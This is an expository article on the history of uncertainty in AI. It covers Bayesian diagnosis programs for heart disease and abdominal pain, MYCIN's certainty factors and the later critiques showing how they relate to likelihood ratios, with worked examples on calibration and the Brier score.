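# How AI systems have represented their own ignorance, from expert systems to large language models

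## Probability, calibration and three kinds of ignorance

An expert system is a computer program that applies knowledge taken from human specialists, usually as if-then rules, to a narrow task such as choosing an antibiotic. Specialists are often unsure of their conclusions, so developers of expert systems had to decide how a program should express doubt and what it should do when it could not answer a question. Developers of large language models, the text-generating neural networks behind today's chatbots, face the same two problems.

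In 1959 Robert Ledley and Lee Lusted proposed treating medical diagnosis as a problem in probability, and during the 1960s physicians and engineers wrote the first programs that did so. Work began at Stanford in 1965 on DENDRAL, which inferred the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements and which many historians count as the first expert system. MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised on bacterial infections, used its own numerical scale instead of probabilities. Companies built many rule-based systems in the 1980s. By the end of that decade researchers had made probability practical for larger problems with belief networks, which are graphs that show which facts affect the probability of others. Neural networks, which learn from examples, came to dominate AI in the 2010s. As of 2026, developers are still trying to make a language model's stated confidence match how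 often it is right.

### Three kinds of ignorance

Suppose a doctor cannot tell whether a patient's stomach pain is appendicitis or something harmless, and she puts the chance of appendicitis at 50%. She does not know which answer is right, and a probability expresses that well.

She may also not know how much to trust the 50%. It could be based on a thousand similar patients, or it could be a guess on her first day in the job. The number is the same either way, but the guess should change much more when new evidence comes in.

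A patient may also have a disease that the doctor has not thought of. However carefully the doctor divides probability among the diseases on her list, the true one gets none. Szolovits, in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics* (1995), describes the same problem in a diagnosis program. If the program treats its list as complete, the probabilities on the list must add up to 100%, so it will still give a patient with some other disease a diagnosis from the list. Adding "other" as an entry would require someone to specify how common "other" is and which symptoms it produces, and Szolovits sees no obvious way to do either.

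These three kinds of ignorance call for different remedies. Another test on the patient may settle which of the listed diseases she has. Records of more patients make the probabilities more trustworthy, but neither remedy is sure to reveal that the list is missing a disease.

### How evidence changes a probability

If 1% of people have a disease, the prior probability that someone has it, before anyone looks at the evidence, is 1%. If a sign appears in 90% of people with the disease and 9% of people without it, the sign is ten times as likely in the first group as in the second. This ratio is called the likelihood ratio.

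Among 10,000 people, 100 are ill, and 90 of those show the sign. Of the 9,900 who are well, 891 also show it. So 981 people have the sign, and only 90 of them, about 9%, are ill. That 9% is the posterior, the probability after taking the evidence into account. Many people expect something close to 90% because they overlook how many healthy people can produce false alarms.

Bayes' theorem, the rule behind this sum, is easiest to use with odds:

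posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are 1 to 99, and the sign raises them to 10 to 99. If the patient shows a second sign that is just as strong, the odds are multiplied by ten again to 100 to 99, a probability of about 50%.

The second multiplication is valid only if the signs are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether the person is ill, knowing about one sign doesn't help us predict the other. (In the whole population the two will still tend to occur together, since both are more common in people who are ill.) If the second "sign" only repeats the first, such as the same laboratory result copied onto another form, the probability stays at 9%. A program that multiplies by ten anyway will report 50%, more than five times the correct figure. Much of the early trouble with uncertainty in expert systems came from some version of this mistake.

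### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated confidence matches how often they are right, so that about 70% of the claims they make with 70% confidence turn out to be true. Measuring calibration takes many cases, because a forecast that a patient has a 70% chance of appendicitis could be a good one whether or not the patient has it.

People are often badly calibrated. *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain* (Hasman, 1999) describes a study of junior hospital doctors who treated fractures in an emergency department. They were more than 90% confident of their diagnoses, but fewer than 60% of the diagnoses were correct.

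But calibration alone is a weak requirement. If half the questions on a long yes-or-no list have the answer yes, a forecaster who says "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated, because half of the claims held at 50% come true. The forecasts are still useless because they lack discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

The Brier score reflects both how well calibrated a forecaster is and how much the forecaster knows. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not), so lower is better. A forecaster who always says 50% is off by 0.5 each time and scores 0.25. One who says 90% on half the questions and 10% on the rest, and whose events happen at those rates, scores 0.09. A third, who is 99% sure of every answer but right only 60% of the time, knows more than the first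 but scores about 0.39, because the penalty for overconfidence outweighs the benefit of the extra knowledge.

The score also rewards honesty. If a forecaster believes an event has probability p but states q, the score to expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The forecaster cannot change the first term on the right, which is the uncertainty of the event itself. The second term is zero only when q equals p, so stating one's true belief gives the best expected score. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, lacks this property because a forecaster who is 60% sure gets the same score by saying 99%.

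### The first diagnosis programs

*A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) applied Bayes' theorem to congenital heart disease. The program used a table of 33 conditions, including "normal", and 50 findings, such as the patient's age, heart murmurs and features of the electrocardiogram. Each cell gave the frequency of one finding in one condition. The team took these frequencies from published reports and the records of 1,035 patients, and for rare defects estimated them from their knowledge of physiology. A physician ticked the findings on a form, and the computer multiplied each condition's prior probability by the matching frequencies, scaled the results to add up to 100%, and printed every condition above 1%.

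The arithmetic was manageable only because of two assumptions, which Szolovits says came to be known as "idiot Bayes". They are that the patient has exactly one of the listed diseases, and that the findings are conditionally independent given the disease. Fifty yes-or-no findings can combine in about a quadrillion ways, and without independence the program would need a frequency for every combination in every disease. Assuming independence reduces this to fifty numbers per disease.

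Warner and colleagues warned that redundant findings would push up the probability of any disease in which those findings are common, and they tried to remove them. For example, clubbed fingers occur in the same heart patients as severe cyanosis (a blue tint of the skin from lack of oxygen), so the team combined the two into a single finding. They also found it useful to count absent findings. In one adult patient, the findings present pointed to tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects. When the program also counted the absent findings, the probability of a simple narrowing at or just below the pulmonary valve rose to 83%, and surgery later confirmed a narrowed valve.

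The one-disease assumption causes problems when a patient has several diseases at once, because the probabilities must still add up to 100% and a higher probability for one disease means lower probabilities for the others. Heckerman and Shwe (1993), in *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults*, ran a model of this type on 20 difficult published cases. In one case, pathologists had established four disorders, but the model gave no disease a probability above 50%.

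*Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) compared the heart program's probabilities with those that three physicians put on their own diagnoses, using 202 observations the physicians made on 74 patients. The program worked from the findings each physician had recorded. On average, it gave the correct diagnosis a probability of 62%, and the physicians gave it 61%. The program's results depended heavily on the quality of the findings, averaging 73% with those of an experienced heart specialist and 50% with those of a doctor still in training. In about one case in ten, it gave the correct diagnosis a probability below 1% and so left it off the printout.

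Toronto and colleagues also carried out an early form of calibration check. For each disease, they added up the probabilities the program had given and compared the total with the number of patients who proved to have it. The program's prior for a normal heart was 10%. Given the evidence, it predicted 24%, and the true share in the cases they checked was 32%. This test is coarser than the usual one, since errors in opposite directions can cancel within a disease. Still, it showed that the prior for a normal heart was far too low for these patients, even though it came from the same laboratory.

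### Abdominal pain, in Leeds and elsewhere

The surgeon Tim de Dombal and his colleagues in Leeds, England, developed the best-known program of this kind. It chose among seven diagnoses for acute abdominal pain, including "non-specific" pain that needed no surgery. The team took the program's probabilities from the records of real patients. According to Hasman, they also tested whether different doctors recorded each item the same way, and dropped the items on which doctors differed too much.

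An eleven-month trial in 1971 tested the program on the 304 emergency patients of one surgical unit. The program used the findings that the registrar, a middle-ranking surgeon, had made on first seeing each patient, and the doctors treating the case did not see its answer. Surgery usually established the true diagnosis. The program's most probable disease was correct in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6%, even though that doctor often came hours later, when the signs were clearer. If surgeons had always followed the program, they would have operated unnecessarily on six patients with suspected appendicitis. They actually did so on more than twenty.

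Eight of the program's 25 failures were in patients whose disease, such as a bleeding ovarian cyst, was not among the seven it could diagnose, so no evidence could have led it to the right answer. De Dombal's team was right to count these cases as errors, because a hospital cannot know in advance that every patient will have a disease on the list. The trial measured accuracy but not whether the doctors' confidence was better calibrated than the program's, because the team thought it wrong to ask doctors for probabilities in an emergency.

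People did much of the screening for patients unsuited to the program. When Wilson, Wilson and colleagues (1977) studied it in the emergency department at Leeds, they excluded 341 of 1,537 patients for reasons such as pain that had lasted more than a week or came from another identifiable condition. Hasman reports that attempts to widen the program's scope, including by adding gynaecological disorders, did not succeed.

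The Leeds program was also hard to move to other hospitals. Warner's team had expected priors to vary from place to place but the frequency of each symptom in each disease to stay the same. In Hasman's account of the Leeds program, both varied. Hospitals had different referral policies, which changed the priors. Doctors in different places also understood the same terms differently, which changed the symptom frequencies and could make the program dangerous to use. Staff needed training before the program worked well.

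*Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), by Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, covered 16,737 patients in eight British hospitals. The program's first choice was right in 3,911 of 5,739 cases, or 68.2%. One cannot attribute the whole drop from 91.8% to the move, because less experienced doctors now collected the findings and often skipped the computer when a case looked obvious. However, the accuracy of the doctors' own initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% before the program arrived to 65.3% afterwards, and the share of inflamed appendixes that had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%.

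It is much less clear that the probabilities caused the improvement. The package included a structured form for recording the patient's history and signs. In the hospitals that tried the parts separately, the form alone raised accuracy from 45.7% to 56.7%, and adding the computer raised it to 64.8%. Adams and colleagues scored a missing diagnosis as an error, and the share of patients whom the first doctor left undiagnosed fell from 14% to 2%, so some of the gain came from doctors giving a diagnosis where they would previously have given none.

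Sutton (1989), in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, credited much of the benefit to the forms and some to the feedback doctors received on their results, and judged the program less accurate than clinicians. In a test on 6,962 cases in three Scottish hospitals, reported in *How accurate is computer-aided diagnosis?* (1989), the program was right in 48–59% of cases, an amended version in 56–62%, and the doctors in 65%. The article's conclusion that programs using Bayes' formula have no useful role in diagnosing abdominal pain seems too strong. A program that is right less often than a doctor may still help if it errs on different patients, and the British trial did find some gain from the computer beyond that from the forms. But the 91.8% from Leeds clearly did not predict how well the program would do in other hospitals.

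To avoid collecting thousands of patient records, de Dombal's group also tried replacing the measured frequencies with clinicians' own estimates, but Hasman notes that this made the program significantly less accurate. Few other fields of medicine had such records. In *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors*, J. Barclay Adams (1976) named the shortage of data as the main practical obstacle to using Bayes' theorem. MYCIN's designers responded to the shortage by asking physicians for a different kind of number.

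## How MYCIN's certainty factors worked

Edward Shortliffe, a doctoral student at Stanford, and the computer scientist Bruce Buchanan needed a way to record the strength of each rule in MYCIN, because the physicians who supplied the rules described their evidence with phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The team first planned to use weights between 0 and 1 that would behave like probabilities, according to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter in which MYCIN's developers look back on their model.

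Shortliffe and Buchanan lacked the records to count the frequencies that a program like Warner's needs. Physicians could have estimated them instead, but a hundred organisms and fifty findings would have required 5,000 estimates, even assuming the findings were conditionally independent.

The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes had raised similar doubts in 1969. They wanted programs to reason about the world in formal logic, and they accepted that these programs would eventually have to handle statements about the probabilities of events. But they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence. They argued that people do not ordinarily have the information needed to choose the numbers, and that it is unclear what number would match someone's conviction about a sentence that begins with "all" or "some".

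If an organism is round, grows in chains and is Gram-positive (it keeps a violet dye in a standard laboratory test), one MYCIN rule assigns a strength of 0.7 to the conclusion that it is a streptococcus. If 0.7 is a probability, the same findings make it 30% probable that the organism is something else. Physicians who accepted the 0.7 rejected the 0.3, because findings typical of streptococcus seemed to them to be no evidence against it. In *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning*, Wyatt (1999) calls this the "paradox of belief".

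The experts had said how much the findings should raise one's belief in streptococcus. That number does not need a matching number for disbelief, so the apparent conflict with probability theory may not be real.

### Belief, disbelief and the certainty factor

Shortliffe and Buchanan defined separate measures for evidence that favours a hypothesis and evidence that counts against it. Write P(h) for the prior probability of a hypothesis h, and P(h|e) for its posterior probability given the evidence e. If the evidence raises the probability, the measure of belief is

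MB = (P(h|e) − P(h)) / (1 − P(h))

and the measure of disbelief, MD, is 0. If the evidence lowers the probability, MB is 0 and

MD = (P(h) − P(h|e)) / P(h)

The certainty factor (CF) is the difference between them:

CF = MB − MD

It runs from −1, when the evidence disproves the hypothesis, to 1, when the evidence proves it.

Suppose a test result raises the probability of an infection from 20% to 60%. The result halves the 80% chance that the patient does not have the infection, so the certainty factor is 0.5. A rise from 80% to 90% also gives 0.5. A doctor therefore cannot work out how probable the infection is now from the certainty factor without knowing how probable it was before.

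The team argued that the prior could be left out because, when many organisms could explain an infection, each has a small prior, and the CF is then close to the posterior probability. (The disease in the earlier example, which went from 1% to about 9%, would get a CF of about 0.08.) But MYCIN also used certainty factors for yes-or-no questions, where the argument fails because one of the two answers must have a prior of at least 50%.

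The definitions give the physicians what they wanted on the 0.7. The certainty factor of "not h" is always the negative of the certainty factor of h, so findings that give streptococcus a certainty factor of 0.7 give "not streptococcus" one of −0.7. However, a certainty factor of 0 can mean either that there is no evidence or that the evidence for and against is equally strong, as Shortliffe (1976) points out in *Details of the Consultation System*. The number therefore doesn't distinguish a doctor who has run no tests from one whose tests conflict.

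Physicians mostly gave their strength of belief directly, on a scale of 1 to 10 by Wyatt's account, rather than calculating certainty factors from probabilities. The formulas were introduced partly because Patrick Suppes, a philosopher on Shortliffe's thesis committee, pressed the team to tie the numbers to conventional probability. Suppes also asked whether the team was modelling how physicians do think or how they ought to think. The team replied that it was doing neither, and that it wanted a program that reached good decisions and that doctors could follow. This helps explain why the developers were slow to worry about the theory. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) later showed that the original definition was inconsistent with the rules MYCIN used to combine the numbers.

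### How MYCIN combined the numbers

MYCIN started with a question, such as what an organism was, and worked backwards. It looked for rules that could answer the question, then tried to determine whether those rules applied by using other rules or asking the physician.

One rule gives a CF of 0.8 to the conclusion that an organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a large family of rod-shaped bacteria, if it is Gram-negative, rod-shaped and aerobic. In Shortliffe's example, the three conditions have CFs of 1.0, 0.8 and 0.6. For conditions joined by "and", MYCIN took the lowest value, here 0.6, as the CF of the whole set. It then multiplied this by the rule's CF of 0.8, which gives the conclusion a CF of 0.48. This multiplication is called serial combination because it passes certainty along a chain of rules. For conditions joined by "or", MYCIN took the highest value.

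Often several rules support the same conclusion. If two of them contribute positive factors x and y, parallel combination gives

x + y − xy

Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model*, illustrates this with a story about Sherlock Holmes. Dr. Watson telephones to say that Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing, but Watson likes practical jokes, so his call supports "alarm" with a CF of only 0.5. Another neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, is more reliable, and a call from her supports it with 0.9. If both of them call, the result is

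0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95

Watson's call leaves the CF for "alarm" 0.5 short of certainty, and Mrs. Gibbons's call closes 90% of that gap, raising the CF to 0.95. The order of the calls doesn't affect the result. Another rule links "alarm" to "burglary" with a CF of 0.99, so the support for a burglary is 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Two negative factors combine in the same way as two positive ones, with the signs reversed.

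These formulas make it easy to add a rule, since the program can combine its contribution with the running total without using the other rules. But the result also depends on how the author writes the rules. Suppose any of three findings would support a diagnosis with a CF of 0.5, and a patient definitely has all three. A single rule with "or" between the findings gives 0.5, while three separate rules give 0.5 after the first, 0.75 after the second and 0.875 after the third. MYCIN's format encouraged authors to write separate rules, and the developers never changed this because they saw no clear need to.

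The total also climbs quickly when many rules agree. Ten rules with certainty factors of 0.3 bring it to 0.97, and ten with factors of 0.1 bring it to 0.65. MYCIN's developers knew that this could make the model unsuitable for some problems, but they did not consider it serious in infectious disease, where only a few important conclusions drew on many rules.

### The 0.2 cutoff and van Melle's revision

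MYCIN treated a conclusion as known only if its certainty factor was above 0.2. If the certainty factor for a condition in a rule was 0.2 or lower, the program counted the condition as false and dropped the rule without checking the remaining conditions. Shortliffe writes only that the team chose the threshold empirically.

The cutoff was mainly meant to save effort. Without it, MYCIN would have pursued very weak leads and asked the doctor more questions whose answers could hardly change its conclusions. Jerry Wallis, who used certainty factors in a later Stanford system, took the idea further. If three rules in a chain have factors of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.7, even a definite answer at the start can give the final conclusion a factor of at most 0.196, so the program has no reason to ask the question along that chain.

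The cutoff also gave MYCIN a simple way to represent not knowing. A rule could depend on whether the program knew an attribute's value, whatever that value was. For yes-or-no attributes, a CF of −0.9 counted as knowledge just as 0.9 did, because it meant a confident "no." The drawback of the cutoff was that a small change in a weak factor could decide whether a rule ran.

This jump made a flaw in the original arithmetic worse. At first MYCIN added up belief and disbelief separately and subtracted one total from the other at the end. Eight or nine supporting rules, each with a CF between 0.4 and 0.8, could bring belief to 0.999. If one contrary rule of 0.8 then succeeded, the result was

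0.999 − 0.8 = 0.199

That is just below the cutoff, so one contrary rule cancelled all the support. The developers report that this sometimes led MYCIN to incorrect conclusions.

In about 1977 Bill van Melle, another member of the group, changed the formula for factors of opposite sign to

(x + y) / (1 − min(|x|, |y|))

where the bottom line subtracts the smaller of the two sizes from 1. The same evidence now gives 0.199 / 0.2, which is more than 0.99. When the two sides are nearly equal the change matters much less: 0.55 against −0.5 gives 0.1, where simple subtraction gives 0.05.

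The new formula also let MYCIN store one running total for each hypothesis instead of separate totals for belief and disbelief. This saved computation but discarded the information needed to distinguish a lack of evidence from conflicting evidence.

### What the numbers mixed together

A few of MYCIN's certainty factors came from published statistics, such as how often each cause of meningitis occurs at different ages. Most were physicians' judgments, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* acknowledges that these judgments contained several different things.

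A certainty factor in MYCIN could reflect how dangerous an organism was as well as how likely it was. Several organisms can infect a burned patient, but in one rule the physicians gave extra weight to *Pseudomonas*, which often kills and resists most common antibiotics. This was medically sensible, because they wanted to make sure the program considered *Pseudomonas* when choosing a treatment.

Another was doubt about the rule itself. A CF of 0.2 could mean that the evidence reliably raises the probability by a modest amount, or that the rule's author was only 20% sure the evidence and conclusion were connected. These are the first two kinds of ignorance described earlier, uncertainty about the patient and uncertainty about the number, and a single certainty factor cannot show which one the author meant. An author who was 90% sure that the right factor was 0.5 had no way to record the 90%.

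As a result, nobody could test certainty factors for calibration. If *Pseudomonas* turned up in burned patients less often than the number seemed to imply, the physicians could reply that they had raised the number on purpose. Toronto and colleagues could check the heart program against its patients because its numbers, unlike certainty factors, were supposed to match frequencies.

The experts who assigned MYCIN's certainty factors seem to have treated the scale more as a set of phrases than as a measurement. Apart from rules whose conclusions were certain, the factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2, which the developers interpreted as "strong" and "weak" association. Very few were negative, probably because people tend to state evidence in a positive form.

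### The argument over 0.05

In February 1976 the team had to decide how to interpret small certainty factors. Victor Yu, a physician writing MYCIN's meningitis rules, gave many clinical findings factors as low as 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. These were too weak to matter alone, and he relied on the program to add them up until they passed the cutoff. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* reprints the electronic messages that followed.

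Carli Scott, who summarised the first meeting, reported that Yu had adjusted his numbers until they worked with the cutoff and the combining formula, and had then settled on a fixed scale. If the findings are certain, it takes five of them at 0.05, three at 0.1, or two at 0.15 to pass the 0.2 cutoff. The scale therefore determined how many findings of a given strength would make the program treat for an organism, much as doctors build up small clues until they decide to act, but it didn't measure how often patients with those findings had the infection.

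William Clancey, then a student on the project, could not see how a finding could be evidence for a conclusion that MYCIN still classed as "not known". He had shown that changing factors by as much as 0.2 above the cutoff did not affect which rules succeeded, but below it a change of 0.05 might matter a great deal. He also doubted that Yu could weigh each finding in isolation, because a doctor who saw them together might notice that they made no sense as a group and ask why.

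A few days later Clancey worked out his objection with an example about whether to carry an umbrella. A forecast of a 20% chance of rain counts 0.1 for rain, summer counts −0.9, and heavy cloud counts 0.1. MYCIN's arithmetic at the time gave −0.71 for all three together, which is strong evidence that the day will stay dry. Clancey's own judgment was 0.5 in favour of rain, because clouds and a forecast of rain mean much more in summer, when he expected neither. (Van Melle's later formula gives −0.88, which is even further from his judgment.)

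Clancey concluded that such rules were not independent, and that their author should have written a rule for the combination. Shortliffe had already instructed rule writers in his thesis to put dependent pieces of evidence into a single rule, but Clancey had read the thesis several times over the previous year without appreciating the point. Since a member of the project had missed this, physicians writing new rules were likely to miss it too.

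Jan Aikins, another member of the group, doubted that medical science was exact enough to distinguish 0.175 from 0.225. She also feared that a doctor in Boston could not add a meningitis rule without disrupting Yu's system. A Stanford specialist had told her that East Coast experts would probably disagree with Stanford's numbers. She thought strict definitions would invite such disagreements, and preferred to leave certainty factors as a rough, common-sense guide to how valid a rule was.

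Yu answered that inviting disagreement was an advantage. If a doctor elsewhere had data against one of his numbers, the team needed to know, since patients' lives were at stake. He also thought a newcomer would find it easier to add rules to a system with written guidelines than to the older rules on blood infections, which had none. Yu had the better argument here, because nobody can show that 0.2 is wrong without knowing what it means.

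Buchanan agreed that the numbers needed firm reference points and did not doubt that Yu's rules worked, but he had a reservation about the certainty-factor model itself. He wrote that everyone knew it needed improving and that he did not want Yu to depend on a combining method the team hoped to replace soon.

### MYCIN against the specialists

Yu's rules did well in the best-known test of the program. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions for meningitis with those of doctors. An earlier trial on blood infections also went well, but its judges knew which advice came from the computer and disagreed among themselves about the right treatment.

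A physician who did not know MYCIN's methods or its meningitis rules selected ten difficult cases from the records of a county hospital. The cases had to include at least one each of viral, bacterial, fungal and tuberculous meningitis, and no more than three could be viral. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student read a summary of each case and prescribed treatment. They had no time limit and could use any reference books. MYCIN received the same information. The tenth prescription for each case was the treatment the patient had actually received at the hospital.

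Eight specialists from other institutions, all of whom had published on meningitis, then judged the prescriptions. The judges saw the prescriptions in random order and a standard format, and did not know that one prescriber was a program. Each judge first wrote down a preferred treatment, then rated every prescription as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. Each prescriber received 80 ratings.

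| Prescriber | Ratings of "equivalent" or "acceptable" | Cases in which most judges accepted the treatment | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 1 | 62.5% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 2 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Fellow | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Faculty 3 | 57.5% | 4 | 0 |
| Actual treatment | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Faculty 4 | 55% | 5 | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 3 | 1 |
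| Faculty 5 | 42.5% | 3 | 0 |
| Student | 30% | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN came first, but it beat the best faculty member by only two ratings out of 80. With ten cases, that lead is far too small to show that MYCIN was better than the specialists. The results do show that it could prescribe at about their level, which was impressive because three of the five faculty members were qualified to be judges themselves. The doctors who had treated the patients also covered every treatable organism, but partly by prescribing more drugs. In six of the ten cases, they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough.

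The scores are all low because the judges often disagreed. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, four judges chose penicillin, as MYCIN had. The other four wanted to add a second drug until the laboratory identified the organism, and rated MYCIN's choice unacceptable. Yu and colleagues thought the judges would have agreed more often on more routine cases.

The trial measured the quality of MYCIN's prescriptions, not its certainty factors. When Yu and colleagues listed reasons for the program's success, they named its detailed and current medical knowledge, its systematic search for rare diseases, and the clinical experience behind its rules. They did not mention the arithmetic of certainty factors. MYCIN succeeded in the trial, but Wyatt notes that doctors never used it routinely.

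### What happened when the numbers changed

In 1979 Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much the precision of MYCIN's certainty factors mattered. They ran the program repeatedly on the same ten meningitis cases, rounding the factors in its rules to coarser and coarser scales. A scale with ten intervals rounded every positive factor to a multiple of 0.1, while one with two intervals rounded it to 0, 0.5 or 1. The program still combined the rounded numbers in the usual way.

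| Intervals between 0 and 1 | Cases with the same list of organisms | Cases with the same therapy |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 5 | 7 | 10 |
| 4 | 8 | 9 |
| 3 | 5 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 |

Rounding to two intervals turns 0.8 into 1, or certainty, and 0.2 into 0, and the physicians' factors clustered around 0.8 and 0.2. This changed the list of suspected organisms in nine cases out of ten, but MYCIN still recommended the same therapy in seven. Rounding to five intervals changed no prescriptions, even though it removes the difference between 0.15 and 0.2 that had seemed so important in 1976.

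*Uncertainty and Evidential Support* attributes this to how MYCIN used its rules. Chains of reasoning were short, and conditions often held with a CF of 1, so errors had little chance to compound. Many conclusions depended on a single rule, which left the program nothing to combine. MYCIN also did not have to identify the exact organism, because one antibiotic can work against many. It kept a group of the highest-scoring organisms, cutting the list at the largest gap between scores, and chose drugs to cover the group. A patient could therefore get the right drug even when the program had ranked the organisms badly.

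So MYCIN's good prescriptions are weak evidence that its certainty factors were right, since it would have written most of the same prescriptions with very different factors. The test was also small, and it changed the size of the numbers but not which findings the rules treated as independent. Rules like those in Clancey's umbrella example would give wrong results on any scale.

The developers already knew of many of these weaknesses. In an internal memo in January 1976, Shortliffe had described five alternative models and favoured seriously considering one that would add prior probabilities. The team never built it, partly for lack of time but mostly because MYCIN was performing so well. Some members also preferred to ask experts for one number per rule, even if a sounder method would need two or more.

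That was a reasonable choice for a program that selected antibiotics. But van Melle's EMYCIN, a version of the program that developers could fill with rules from other fields, spread certainty factors beyond infectious disease, and they became the standard way to handle uncertainty in rule-based systems. Not all of those systems could rely on short chains of reasoning or on a treatment that worked for several diagnoses. Shortliffe himself later set out the model's theoretical and practical limits with Heckerman in *From Certainty Factors to Belief Networks*, which recommended a return to probability.

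## Where certainty factors went wrong

J. Barclay Adams's 1976 article on the obstacles to using Bayes' theorem was also an early mathematical critique of certainty factors. MYCIN ranked organisms by certainty factor before it chose drugs, and Adams showed that this could place a less probable organism above a more probable one. Suppose a patient may have either or both of two conditions, and a test result raises the probability of the first from 80% to 90% and of the second from 20% to 80%. The certainty factor is the fraction of the remaining gap to certainty that the result closes, which is 0.5 for the first condition and 0.75 for the second. The program therefore ranks the second condition higher, although the first is more probable.

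This happens because a certainty factor measures how much the evidence changed a belief, not how strong the belief is afterward. If all the hypotheses have the same prior, ranking them by certainty factor gives the same order as ranking them by probability. The two orders also nearly agree if every prior is small, as MYCIN's developers assumed for organisms. They are more likely to differ in a field where some faults are common and others are rare.

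The way the team questioned its experts made the confusion worse. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* reports that in early versions of MYCIN, the team asked experts how strongly they believed a hypothesis given the evidence. That is a question about the final belief. An expert who thought an infection 80% likely after a test might well answer 0.8, whether the test had raised the probability from 20% or from 75%.

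Adams also found that much of the model was ordinary probability theory. He could derive MYCIN's rule for combining belief from Bayes' theorem, but only by assuming that the findings were independent both in the whole population and within the groups with and without the disease. Findings are usually not independent in the whole population, because two signs of the same disease tend to occur together.

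It also means that experts can't choose their numbers freely. If a disease has a prior of 1 in 11 and a finding has a certainty factor of 0.7, then by the original definition the finding makes the disease eight times as probable, or about 73%. A second finding that also has a factor of 0.7, and is independent in Adams's sense, multiplies the probability by eight again, to 582%. To keep the total at or below 100%, the second finding would need a factor below 0.04. MYCIN's formula combines the two factors into a plausible-looking 0.91, so nothing in the program would have alerted the physicians that their numbers contradicted each other.

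### Bayes' theorem inside the combining formula

David Heckerman, then at Stanford, found a more basic contradiction in 1985. Under Shortliffe and Buchanan's definition, the same two laboratory reports could lead a doctor to different conclusions depending on the order in which they arrived. If a hypothesis starts with a probability of 40%, supporting evidence with a certainty factor of 0.7 raises it to 82%, and contrary evidence with a certainty factor of −0.5 then halves it to 41%. In the opposite order, the contrary evidence halves 40% to 20%, and the supporting evidence raises that to 76%.

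MYCIN's combining formulas give the same result whatever order the evidence comes in, so they cannot match the definition, whose result depends on the order. Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties the formulas were meant to have. The order of the evidence should not matter, a factor of 0 should change nothing, equal factors for and against should cancel, and a rule's factor should stay the same whatever else the program knows. He proved that any measure of the change from prior to posterior probability with these properties must be a rescaled likelihood ratio.

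For supporting evidence with a likelihood ratio of λ, the scale that fits MYCIN's formula is

CF = (λ − 1) / λ = 1 − 1/λ

The distance from the certainty factor to 1 is then 1/λ. When MYCIN combines two positive factors x and y, it multiplies these distances:

1 − (x + y − xy) = (1 − x)(1 − y)

Multiplying the values of 1/λ for two pieces of evidence is equivalent to multiplying their likelihood ratios, as Bayes' theorem requires when the evidence is conditionally independent. For evidence against a hypothesis, the corresponding scale is λ − 1, and van Melle's formula for combining factors of opposite sign also follows exactly. His revision had therefore made MYCIN consistent with Bayes' theorem, which its designers had set aside.

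In Heckerman's version of the burglar-alarm story, Watson has an 80% chance of calling Holmes if the alarm is ringing and a 40% chance if it is not. His call therefore has a likelihood ratio of 2, which corresponds to a certainty factor of 1 − 1/2, or 0.5. Mrs. Gibbons has a 40% chance of calling if the alarm is ringing and a 4% chance if it is not, so her call has a ratio of 10 and a factor of 0.9. Together the calls have a ratio of 20, which corresponds to a factor of 0.95, the same value that MYCIN's formula gives when it combines 0.5 and 0.9.

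But Holmes can learn very little from 0.95 until he knows how often the alarm rings. If the prior is 1 in 1,000, the odds rise from 1:999 to 20:999, and the probability that the alarm is ringing is about 2%. With a prior of 10% it would be 69%, and with a prior of 50% it would be 95%. Under the original definition, a factor of 0.95 would raise a prior of 1 in 1,000 to about 95%. An expert who followed the definition and a program that followed the formula could therefore start from the same number and reach probabilities that differ by a factor of nearly fifty.

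The likelihood ratio also explains why ten rules with factors of only 0.3 produce a total of 0.97. Each rule has a likelihood ratio of about 1.43, and multiplying all ten gives about 35. If the ten findings are conditionally independent, that total is correct, though a disease with a prior probability of 1 in 1,000 would still have a probability of only 3%. If all ten are signs of the same fever, the combined ratio should be closer to 1.43 than to 35.

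MYCIN's developers recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that they considered adding a damping factor to slow the rise of certainty factors but never built one. It would have been a poor remedy because a fixed amount of damping would undercount independent findings and could still overcount repeated ones.

The formula for passing certainty along a chain of rules fits probability theory less well. Suppose extroverts are more likely than other people to do social work, and liking solo backpacking is evidence that someone is not an extrovert. Learning that a person likes solo backpacking should make social work less likely. MYCIN's formula gives 0, because a rule runs only when its condition is believed, and the program has no number for how a false condition affects the conclusion. When Heckerman supplied one, a factor of −0.4, the result became −0.2. Someone writing rules for MYCIN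 could add another for the negative case, but the format didn't require it.

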